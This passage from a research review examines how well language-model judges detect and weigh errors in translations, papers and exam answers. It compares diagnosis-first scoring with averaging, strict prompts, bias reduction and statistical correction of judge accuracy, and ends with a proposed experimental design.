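The models did worse on the WMT 2025 texts, with an F1 of 0.30 or 0.31 for all errors, compared with 0.45 between human annotators. When the researchers counted matching characters instead of overlapping marks, the models' F1 fell to between 0.16 and 0.18, while the human figure hardly changed (0.43). So the models often marked the right area but not the same stretch of text as people did. WMT's own 2025 evaluation found a similar gap, with 9–13% for the best systems and 47% for people. The models may have done better on the 2023 texts partly because they had seen those annotations in training, a risk that Almaghout and colleagues acknowledge.

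### Accurate translations in the wrong kind of Arabic

The WMT 2025 texts include translations from English into Egyptian Arabic. The researchers estimate that 60% of these were actually in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. The instructions for both people and models were to mark a translation in the wrong variety as one error and score it 0.

People agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.90 for every kind of text. The models gave the same translations high scores because the meaning was right. Alpha between models and people was negative, meaning they agreed less than expected by chance.

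Listing errors couldn't have prevented this, because the prompt's output format put the score before the list. The result therefore shows that models can fail to follow a plain scoring rule, but not how they would have scored the texts if they had diagnosed them first. It's also unclear whether they failed to recognise the variety or recognised it and scored the meaning anyway. Asking them separately which variety each text was in would settle that.

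### Planted errors

F1 drops both when a model misses errors and when it reports errors that aren't there. To measure missed errors alone, researchers can plant errors in a text and count how many a model finds. Several recent studies have done this with scientific papers, which are much longer than the texts judges usually grade and are often hard to check.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, built a test from 713 altered copies of machine-learning papers, each with one planted error:

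1. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 picked out a paper's main claims and rewrote passages so that one of the claims no longer held.
2. The same model, without any memory of the change, looked for the error. If it succeeded, the researchers discarded that error as too easy.
3. Five models read the altered papers and listed up to ten suspect passages each, with the most serious first.

GPT 5 did best, but the ten passages it chose included the planted error in only 39.1% of cases, and its first choice was right in 9.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 21.5% of the errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.8%. These figures are low partly by design. Only 7% of the errors that GPT 5 wrote, and 39% of Gemini's, passed the filters for validity and difficulty, so the results are weak evidence of how many ordinary errors the models would miss.

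Newer models have done much better on tests without such a strict filter. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 found 71 of them. The worst system, a commercial review tool, found 30. Different systems missed different errors, so together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence.

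Planted errors may differ from the ones people make. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) instead used 29 real errors in equations and proofs, from 26 papers in mathematics and computer science. A single run of Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them.

### Does telling a model to look for errors help?

It usually does, which supports one part of the case for diagnosis. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee's report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check. In the astrophysics papers, the models reported these shares of the planted errors:

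| Model | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

Claude and Gemini reported far more errors with the detailed instructions, while GPT-5.5 reported about the same number. Claude and Gemini may have noticed some of these errors the first time but left them out of their shorter reports. A judge that has to work from a list of errors can't account for unreported ones, even if the model noticed them.

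*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that two other models found 12.1% of errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% with a prompt that stressed verification. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any of the errors that reversed a trend, although such errors could reverse a paper's conclusion.

Instructions can't supply information that a model lacks, though. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 found only 18% of the errors in how the astrophysics papers described other work, while a system that had to fetch and read the cited papers found 47%. This advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, which Zubeldia and colleagues suggest is because the models had already learned more of that literature.

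More reasoning can also make a model report too few errors. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 to mark errors in short texts generated from data, such as weather forecasts and football reports. When prompted to reason first, it marked 0.8 errors per text instead of 2.4, and its F1 against the researchers' own annotations fell from 0.20 to 0.09. It often generated a justification for an error and then left the error out. The same instruction barely changed the results of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering by default.

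### Errors that don't exist

When a model marks something that a person didn't, comparing their marks doesn't show whether the model was wrong or the person missed it. Kasner and colleagues therefore checked 216 marks by hand, without knowing which of six models had made each one. Half of the marks were for errors in texts generated from data, and half were for propaganda techniques in news articles.

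The researchers judged 49.5% of the marks fully correct and another 9.2% partly correct. For models that reason before answering, 56.4% were fully correct. The sample had equal numbers of marks from every category, so rare categories affect these figures more than they would in ordinary use.

Some of the false reports came from excessive strictness, such as marking rounded numbers as misleading. Others came from misreading the data, as when a model reported that wind speed measurements were missing when they were present. In one case, the model marked a passage as an error but explained that the passage agreed with the data.

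The models also often found a real problem but gave it the wrong type. An MQM formula based only on severity would still deduct the right number of points. But ErrEval uses error types to choose which errors to give the judge for each criterion, so a wrong type can keep a relevant error from the judge. Its detector gets about one label in six wrong.

Some models report errors in almost every translation. On the WMT 2025 texts, people had an F1 of 0.47 for identifying error-free translations, compared with 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3.1. When a person considered a translation error-free, DeepSeek-V3.1 rarely agreed.

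A model that makes more comments is also more likely to hit a planted error. GPT-5.5 found 71 planted errors in the ten psychology papers, but it made 512 comments, or about 51 comments per paper. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were right, and many may be, since the original papers had flaws of their own. But if a formula with a cap of 25 points deducted even one point for each comment, a typical paper would score zero.

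False warnings do the most damage when real errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for invented citations, assumes that 2% of citations are invented, as a realistic rate. It reports that at this rate, more than 19 in 20 warnings from a tool that flags too freely are false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 citations are invented, and a tool catches 18 of them but also flags 40% of the 980 real ones. It then gives 392 false warnings and 18 correct ones.

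The best recent systems make fewer false claims of error. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their reviewers on unaltered papers, and most had false-positive rates below 10%. But they counted only clear claims of error, not remarks that were made with low confidence or open to interpretation. A judge that also deducted points for those remarks could have a higher false-positive rate.

### Right diagnosis, wrong penalty

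In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on 224 answers that high-school students had written in mathematics exams. They gave each judge the problem, the answer and a reference solution showing the marks for each step, and prompted it to work out which steps were correct, check for major errors and then award marks. For comparison, the judges also graded 224 language-model answers to the same problems.

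| Judge | Same mark as the expert, students' answers | Two or more marks off, students' answers | Two or more marks off, models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second person graded 50 of the students' answers. The two people gave the same mark 82% of the time and were never two marks apart. With only 50 answers, the true rate of two-mark gaps could still be as high as about 6%, but that is far below the rate for any of the judges. The last column is more relevant to judges of generated text, and it shows fewer large errors, though still many.

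Mao and colleagues then looked for the causes of the 64 cases in which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two marks off on a student's answer. In 26 of them (40.6%), the disagreement was about how severely to penalise a mistake. Another 20 concerned gaps in the logic, which the judge often overlooked or excused, and 18 concerned skipped steps or unusual presentation.

In one case, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro labelled this a "major error", but gave credit for the later steps because they followed correctly from the wrong function. It awarded 11 marks out of 14, while the expert gave 2. In another case, a student concluded that a sequence was geometric after checking only the first few terms, and later left a term out of a sum. The judge identified both faults but gave 10 marks out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

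Diagnosing errors first can't correct scores like these, because the judge had already found the errors but deducted too few marks for them. Many teachers give marks for sound work after an early slip, but this exam's marking scheme didn't allow it. The prompt may have contributed to some of this leniency, since it ended by telling judges to credit correct reasoning even if the presentation could be better. The experts, however, deducted marks for steps that students hadn't written down.

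Mao and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the judge write out a step-by-step check before giving the mark. This is close to a direct test of diagnosing first, because the ordinary prompt had the judge give the mark before the explanation. With the step-by-step prompt, the share of answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two marks off rose from 28.7% to 34.8%.

That result counts against the idea that writing down the errors is enough, but it isn't a clean test because the new prompt also told the judge to note whether the steps after the first error were consistent with it. That instruction may have drawn attention to the kind of work the judge was already giving too much credit. A fairer prompt would ask for the same check and state plainly when an early error cancels later marks.

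### Which errors seem worst?

Severity is easier to study when the errors are obvious. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed one character in each of a set of Chinese picture descriptions, so that a man in a yellow shirt became a woman, a boy, a man in a purple shirt or a man in a yellow coat. Twenty-five students and four models scored the descriptions from 0 to 100, comparing each one either with the picture or with a correct description. Two of the models, both from DeepSeek, can't process pictures, so they used only the correct descriptions.

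The table shows how many points lower each error scored than a wrong age. A negative number means that it scored higher.

| Error | People | GPT-4o | Doubao | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong gender | 26.4 | 8.5 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 13.3 |
| Wrong colour | 16.3 | −1.7 | 7.3 | −1.0 | −4.4 |
| Wrong type of clothing | −4.5 | −10.9 | 0.6 | −8.3 | −10.8 |

People and models both rated a wrong gender as the most serious error. People also rated a wrong colour as much more serious than a wrong age, but the only model that did the same was Doubao, from ByteDance. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the human brain processes colour in a special way, but they didn't test that explanation. The main experiment used only eight pictures, so the exact figures may not hold for other images.

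People don't have one fixed ranking either. In an earlier experiment with a slightly different design, which Sun and colleagues set out to update, people considered a wrong colour even worse than a wrong gender. Participants in both experiments still considered those two errors more serious than errors in age or clothing. An MQM rater could reasonably call all four errors major, and the formula would then deduct five points for each, so the score wouldn't reflect that difference in seriousness.

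The models' penalties also depended on what they compared the text with. GPT-4o scored descriptions with a wrong age about 32 points higher when it checked them against a correct description than when it checked them against the picture. People's scores differed by about two points. Penalties or pass marks set with one kind of source may therefore not suit another.

### How far does human disagreement excuse the models?

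People are unreliable at this task too. Kasner and colleagues checked 108 marks that crowdworkers had made on the texts generated from data, and accepted only 45.3% as correct, although the crowdworkers had passed a qualifying test. The models' figure of 49.5% also covers the propaganda articles, which were harder, so the models may well have been more accurate than the crowdworkers on the same texts.

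This makes agreement with people a poor measure of a model's accuracy. When the researchers counted only the model marks they had judged correct, these overlapped with the crowdworkers' marks by 24%, or 51% if the type of error didn't have to match. Many of the marks that look like a model's mistakes may be real errors that people overlooked. Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment by Zouhar and colleagues in which people marked 1.6 errors per segment with suggestions from a model and 0.5 without. Some of the extra marks may have been false suggestions that people accepted.

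Two raters can also list different problems in the same text without either being wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts asked for the limitations of a cancer research paper tended to name different but complementary ones, while models tended to name the same ones. Yet most of the models' ratings of the strength of the evidence were within one level of the experts' consensus. Raters can therefore agree on a score while giving different reasons for it.

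Even a perfect judge cannot get a perfect F1 when it is scored against people who miss errors. Suppose a translation has 20 real errors, and two people each mark a random half of them and nothing else. On average, five of their ten marks coincide, so the F1 between them is 0.5, almost the same as on the WMT 2023 texts. A perfect judge would mark all 20. Scored against either person, it would find all ten errors that person marked, but its other ten marks would count as false, so its F1 would be only 0.67.

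Scores have a similar limit. If two raters' scores correlate at ρ and their mistakes are independent, a judge that knew the true quality of every text would have an expected correlation with one rater of

r = √ρ

and with the average of k raters of

r = √[kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)]

With ρ = 0.36, the highest correlation a judge can reach is 0.60 against one rater and 0.79 against the average of three. A judge with a correlation of 0.55 would be close to the first limit but well below the second. Collecting more ratings for each text therefore raises the limit, if the raters don't all make the same mistakes.

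So a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other and still not be very good. On Apple's web texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached this higher agreement for 25 of the 70 language pairs and did significantly worse than people for only seven. But 20 of those 25 were pairs without English, where agreement between people was especially low. Almaghout and colleagues warn against concluding that the model could replace people there.

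For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, the two sets of human scores agreed with each other at about chance level or below, and Gemini agreed with one set much better than with the other. The researchers take this as a sign that one round of annotation went wrong. This is a good reason to recheck the annotations, but Gemini's agreement with one set doesn't prove which round was right.

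The models' poor results on minor errors and on whether a long translation is free of errors are understandable, because people disagree about these too. When people judged whether the WMT 2023 texts were error-free, the F1 between them was only 0.10. Human disagreement doesn't excuse the models' scores for Egyptian Arabic or the exam answers, where people agreed closely and the models were far off. In both cases the human raters had a definite rule for how much to deduct for a fault. A translation in the wrong variety got 0, and the marking scheme listed the marks for each step of a solution. The models received the same rules but often didn't apply them as people did.

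## Could a simpler correction do as well?

A judge that lists errors before scoring also writes more text, usually gets a more detailed description of what counts as a fault, and may become stricter. Any of these changes could bring its scores closer to people's, even if the list itself contributed nothing. Researchers have tested most of these changes without error lists, and some of the gains are as large as those credited to listing errors. Developers can also use human labels to correct a judge's average score, but this doesn't identify the poor texts.

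### More reasoning or more samples

A language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so a judge may score the same text differently each time. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) compared the average of five such scores with a single score produced without randomness. GPT-4o scored answers to open-ended tasks on a scale of 1 to 5, either directly or after writing feedback. The table shows correlations with human scores.

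| Prompt includes | Feedback, one score | Feedback, average of five | No feedback, one score | No feedback, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.635 | 0.666 | 0.636 | 0.664 |
| Criteria only | 0.614 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.641 |
| Reference answer only | 0.571 | 0.591 | 0.507 | 0.570 |
| Neither | 0.466 | 0.487 | 0.378 | 0.422 |

With the full prompt, writing feedback made almost no difference, while averaging raised the correlation by about 0.03. For Llama 3.1 70B, averaging raised it from 0.593 to 0.641. In ErrEval, diagnosis raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.015 on the main test set. The tasks differ, so these results don't show that averaging is the better method, but a study of diagnosis should check that averaging alone doesn't produce a similar gain.

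The average did better than the median or the most common of the five scores, probably because it can fall between whole scores such as 4 and 5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) gets the same benefit from a single run with the probability-weighted average that Narayanan also used. This average beat the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. With averaging, judges that didn't reason first beat judges that did in 30 of 40 comparisons, perhaps because a judge puts nearly all its probability on 4 once its reasoning has pointed to a 4.

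Averaging a judge's scores reduces random variation but not leniency. If each score is the text's true quality plus a constant for leniency plus random noise, averaging k scores divides the variance of the noise by k and leaves the constant unchanged. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating of the same response, so the noise is substantial.

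Reasoning helps more when the judge is weak or the prompt gives little guidance. In the table, feedback added 0.065 to the averaged scores when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning improved Qwen 3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), weaker models became much less consistent without reasoning, but DeepSeek-V3 did not. So if a small judge improves when it lists errors, some of the improvement may come from reasoning in general rather than from listing errors.

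### Clearer instructions and different scales

Yamauchi and colleagues found that removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation from 0.666 to 0.591. Neither averaging nor feedback changed the correlation as much when the full prompt was used. Describing only the lowest and highest scores worked about as well as describing all five.

Prompts for diagnosis usually define the errors. ErrEval, for example, gives the judge both the labels and their definitions. A definition of "Information Not Mentioned" could lead a judge to check the passage even if no detector had examined the question. A fair baseline would therefore define all the relevant errors without indicating which ones apply.

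Detailed instructions can also change a judge's leniency without making it more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models check 600 answers to difficult questions against the correct answers. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. Detailed prompts hardly affected accuracy, but they lowered the share of mistakes in which a judge accepted a wrong answer by 28.9 percentage points. Lower reasoning effort changed neither figure. The accuracy is probably overstated, because the researchers treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed on it.

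The choice of rating scale matters too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate 150 items from six datasets on three scales. They compared the students' average with the models' average using the intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's r, falls when one group scores consistently higher than the other.

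| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six datasets | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| SummEval summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| MT-Bench chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but the scales ranked differently on chatbot answers. Each dataset contributed only 25 items, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The students agreed with each other least on the 0–10 scale, so the judges may not be the only reason for its poor result.

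Vaugrante and Hagendorff reached a different conclusion when they compared scales for rating the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. Judges using 0–1 or 0–100 were off by 0.44 points on average after conversion to the human raters' seven-point scale, compared with 0.55 for judges using 1–7 or −3 to 3. No scale is best for every task, but a study that replaces a score out of 100 with a total of penalties, as the early translation studies did, both changes the scale and adds a diagnosis. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) found that models listing translation errors were too critical, and that having them use a severity scale made their scores correlate better with people's.

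### Telling the judge to be strict

The simplest way to reduce overrating is to ask the judge for lower scores. *Beyond Consensus: Downward Bias and Role Asymmetry in Multi-Agent LLM Judges* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary prompt with one that told the judge to be strict. The results are averages over six models, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Korean essays | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
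| Average human score | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| Average score, ordinary prompt | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Average score, strict prompt | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Rank correlation with people, ordinary prompt | 0.504 | 0.458 |
| Rank correlation with people, strict prompt | 0.499 | 0.447 |

The strict prompt lowered the judges' scores but didn't improve their ranking of the texts. These judges already scored lower than people did, so the prompt also moved their scores further from the human scores. The same prompt would bring a lenient judge's scores closer to human scores and reduce its overestimation rate, but the judge would be no better at telling good texts from poor ones.

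The tone of a prompt may have a similar effect. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) treats politeness as a possible cause of a shift in how severely the judge scores. If the shift moves the judge's average score closer to the human average, kappa should rise, even if the order of the scores stays the same.

However, a uniform shift is often the wrong correction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used a 0–1000 scale for one set of essays. On average, judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low, though noise in the human scores exaggerates both figures. Lowering every score would reduce the error on the weak essays but increase it on the strong ones. Stretching the scores away from the middle would reduce both errors, but working out how far to stretch them would require human scores.

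### Methods for reducing bias

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested nine ways of reducing biases such as a preference for formatted or longer answers. The judges chose the better of two answers or called a tie. The combined method that did best on ordinary chatbot answers (MT-Bench) had the judge score five criteria and reason step by step, then repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. If the judge's choice changed, the result was a tie. The table shows how often the verdict matched the human label.

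| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

On MT-Bench, three judges improved by 4.5 to 11.5 points without listing any errors. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, the method made three judges worse. The reversed comparison probably caused this, because it turns some correct choices into ties, which are always wrong on this dataset. Step-by-step reasoning alone never lowered agreement on either dataset, and it raised Claude's on LLMBar to 87.0%. Scoring the five criteria alone had little effect on MT-Bench and lowered Llama's agreement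 on LLMBar to 58.5%.

In these tests, the judge chose between two answers, so the results don't measure overrating. But a judge that improves by several points when asked to reason and score criteria could improve as much when asked to list errors, for the same reasons.

### Correcting the average

If developers only want to know what share of a system's outputs is good, they can correct for the judge's mistakes with arithmetic. Let g be the true share of good outputs, and TPR and TNR the judge's true positive and true negative rates. The share it accepts overall is

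p = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms that contain g gives p = g × (TPR + TNR − 1) + (1 − TNR), and so

g = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, roughly like the better judges of program feedback, and 80% of a system's outputs are good. The judge accepts 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.75, or 91.8%, of the outputs. The formula corrects this to (0.918 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 0.80, which is the true share of good outputs.

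In practice, the two rates are estimates. The next table shows the effect of a five-point error in the estimated TNR, for this judge and for a stronger one with the same TPR.

| | Weak judge (TNR 0.25) | Strong judge (TNR 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Share the judge accepts | 91.8% | 79.8% |
| Corrected share, with the right TNR | 80% | 80% |
| Corrected share, with TNR five points too high | 84% | 81% |
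| Corrected share, with TNR five points too low | 74% | 79% |

The weak judge accepts 96% of good outputs and 75% of bad ones, so if a system went from producing only bad outputs to only good ones, the share accepted would rise by just 21 points. The formula stretches those 21 points over the whole range from 0 to 100%, which magnifies any error in p almost fivefold. A small error in the TPR also shifts the result. If the true value is 0.96, an estimate of 0.98 gives a corrected share of 73%, and an estimate of 0.94 gives 88%. If a judge accepts good and bad outputs equally often, the denominator is zero and its verdicts contain no information about quality.

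### How many human labels does it take?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, use this formula and add a confidence interval. People first label a calibration set of outputs, which the judge also labels, to estimate the two rates. If the set contains m₁ good and m₀ bad outputs, and the judge has labelled a very large number of other outputs, the variance of the corrected share is roughly

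[(1 − g)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + g² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

With 100 good and 100 bad labelled outputs, the corrected estimate would have a 95% interval of about 63% to 97% for the weak judge in the example, and 76% to 84% for the strong judge. Labelling 200 random outputs by hand, without a judge, would give about 74% to 86%. The weak judge's corrected estimate is therefore less precise than one from hand labelling alone.

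Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than using the same labels directly. If the TPR and TNR are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half of the outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, although stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

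The correction removed most of the bias from GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of how often six models won on Chatbot Arena. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

This method works even when the calibration set and the tested system's outputs contain different shares of good outputs, as long as the judge's two rates are the same for both. The rates can change if a new system makes subtler mistakes, because the judge will then reject a smaller share of its bad outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for groups of texts, such as short and long ones. They also extend the method to more than two grades, which requires a rate for every combination of true grade and judged grade.

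When human labels are scarce, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the system's failure rate and the judge's two rates together, and limit the judge's rates to a range that is plausible given those labels. This adds a small bias but makes the estimates vary less. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped texts by the judge's confidence.

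Jain and colleagues applied the equation for p above to many judges at once. Pairing 14 writers of feedback with 14 judges gave them 196 acceptance rates and 42 unknowns: the share of valid comments for each writer, and the TPR and TNR of each judge. They used regression to find the values that best reproduce the 196 rates, with a penalty for departing from the human labels available for some of the writers. They gave errors in the TNR ten times the weight of errors in the TPR.

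Without human labels, the largest error in a writer's estimated share of valid comments was 15.8 points, because the regression reproduced the judges' leniency. Labels for one writer reduced the error to about the level of the best voting method, and labels for five writers reduced it to 1.2 points. This comparison favours the regression, though. Calibrating on five of the six labelled writers left only one for testing, so the 1.2 is an average of six errors, one per writer, while the 2.8 points for voting is the largest of six. Labelling the comments of five writers also took about 200 hours of work. The method assumes that each judge's rates are the same for every writer, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption.

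### What a corrected average leaves out

In the example with the weak judge, 918 of every 1,000 outputs pass, and 150 of those are bad. The correction shows that about 800 outputs are good, but not which of the 918 to remove. Adding more judges doesn't always help either. More than a quarter of the invalid comments in Jain and colleagues' data passed all 14 judges, so no way of counting the votes could have identified them.

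Rescaling individual scores has a similar limit. Suppose a judge gives 4.5 to the library summary with the wrong date and 4 to the dull but accurate one, while people give them 2 and 4. Developers could subtract a point from every score or stretch the scale, but any rule that preserves the scores' order still ranks the inaccurate summary first and leaves the rank correlation with people's scores unchanged. A judge that detects the wrong date can rank the accurate summary first.

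Uniform strictness can't raise a Pearson correlation, so it can't explain the better correlations that Fu and colleagues reported in ErrEval. Better instructions or additional reasoning could explain them, because they can change the order of the texts.

The methods also differ in what they cost and whom they help.

| Method | Extra computation per text | Human labels needed | Can improve the order of texts | Help for someone fixing the text |
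|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | Almost none | Some, to check the level | Hardly | None |
| Clearer criteria | A longer prompt | None | Yes | Little |
| Average of five scores | Five short answers, or one if probabilities are available | None | Yes | None |
| Reasoning first | A longer answer | None | Yes | Some, if it names specific faults |
| Statistical correction | None | Often hundreds | No | None |
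| Judge's own error list | A longer answer | None, or a few examples | Yes | The place and type of each error, if correct |
| Trained detector | A second, often small, model | Labelled errors for training | Yes | The type of error, and sometimes the place |

For comparing two systems, averaging and clear criteria are the obvious things to try first. But an editor who has to repair the library summary can't use its average score of 3.4, or the fact that 80% of the summaries are good. For that editor, diagnosis could be worth doing even if it improved scores no more than averaging did, provided the errors it finds are real.

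Developers can combine these methods. A judge could list errors and score the text several times, and developers could then correct the average score against human labels. They should test each addition separately, because the simpler ones might supply most of the improvement.

### A comparison that would isolate diagnosis

Song and colleagues' study is a useful model because they changed one part of the procedure at a time while keeping the text, criteria, scale and judge the same. A test of diagnosing errors first could take the same approach with five versions of the same prompt.

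| Before scoring, the judge has | What the version is for |
|---|---|
| No error list, but equal computation | Measures what reasoning or averaging achieves alone |
| Its own list | Shows whether naming errors helps |
| A trained detector's list | Shows whether better detection helps further |
| A list written by people | Shows how much an accurate diagnosis could add |
| A false list | Shows how far the judge follows any list |

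Every version of the prompt should define the same error types and ask for the score last. If the judge writes 300 words when it lists errors, the version without a list should also get 300 words, either for general comments or for several scores to average. Testing both would be best, because they help for different reasons. The computation used to run the detector should count as well.

The false list of errors could come from another text, with about the same number of errors, worded the same way and with the same severities. Some poor texts should also come with a list that reports no errors. If false lists reduce overrating as much as accurate ones do, the judge has only become stricter. This is worth testing because judges can be swayed by whatever text they receive. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), judges checked answers to factual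 questions, of which only 23.2% were correct. Llama 3 70B accepted 66% of the answers when it saw them alone and 79% when it also saw the reasoning behind them. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed, falling from 44% to 41%, so the result for one judge may not hold for another.

Different people should write the error lists and score the texts, or the raters' opinions will end up in the prompt. The raters should also give ordinary scores rather than add up penalties, because adding up penalties would favour judges that list errors.

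The results should include the rank correlation on single texts, the overestimation rate and the share of good texts that the judge marks down. Researchers could then use a separate set of texts to adjust each version of the judge to the same average score. If diagnosing errors first still gave a lower overestimation rate, greater strictness could not be the reason.

The test also needs enough poor texts. If each version scored different texts, a study would need about 290 poor ones per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the overestimation rate from 80% to 70%. Fewer should be enough if every version scores the same texts, but if most outputs are good, a random sample would still have to be large to include enough poor ones.
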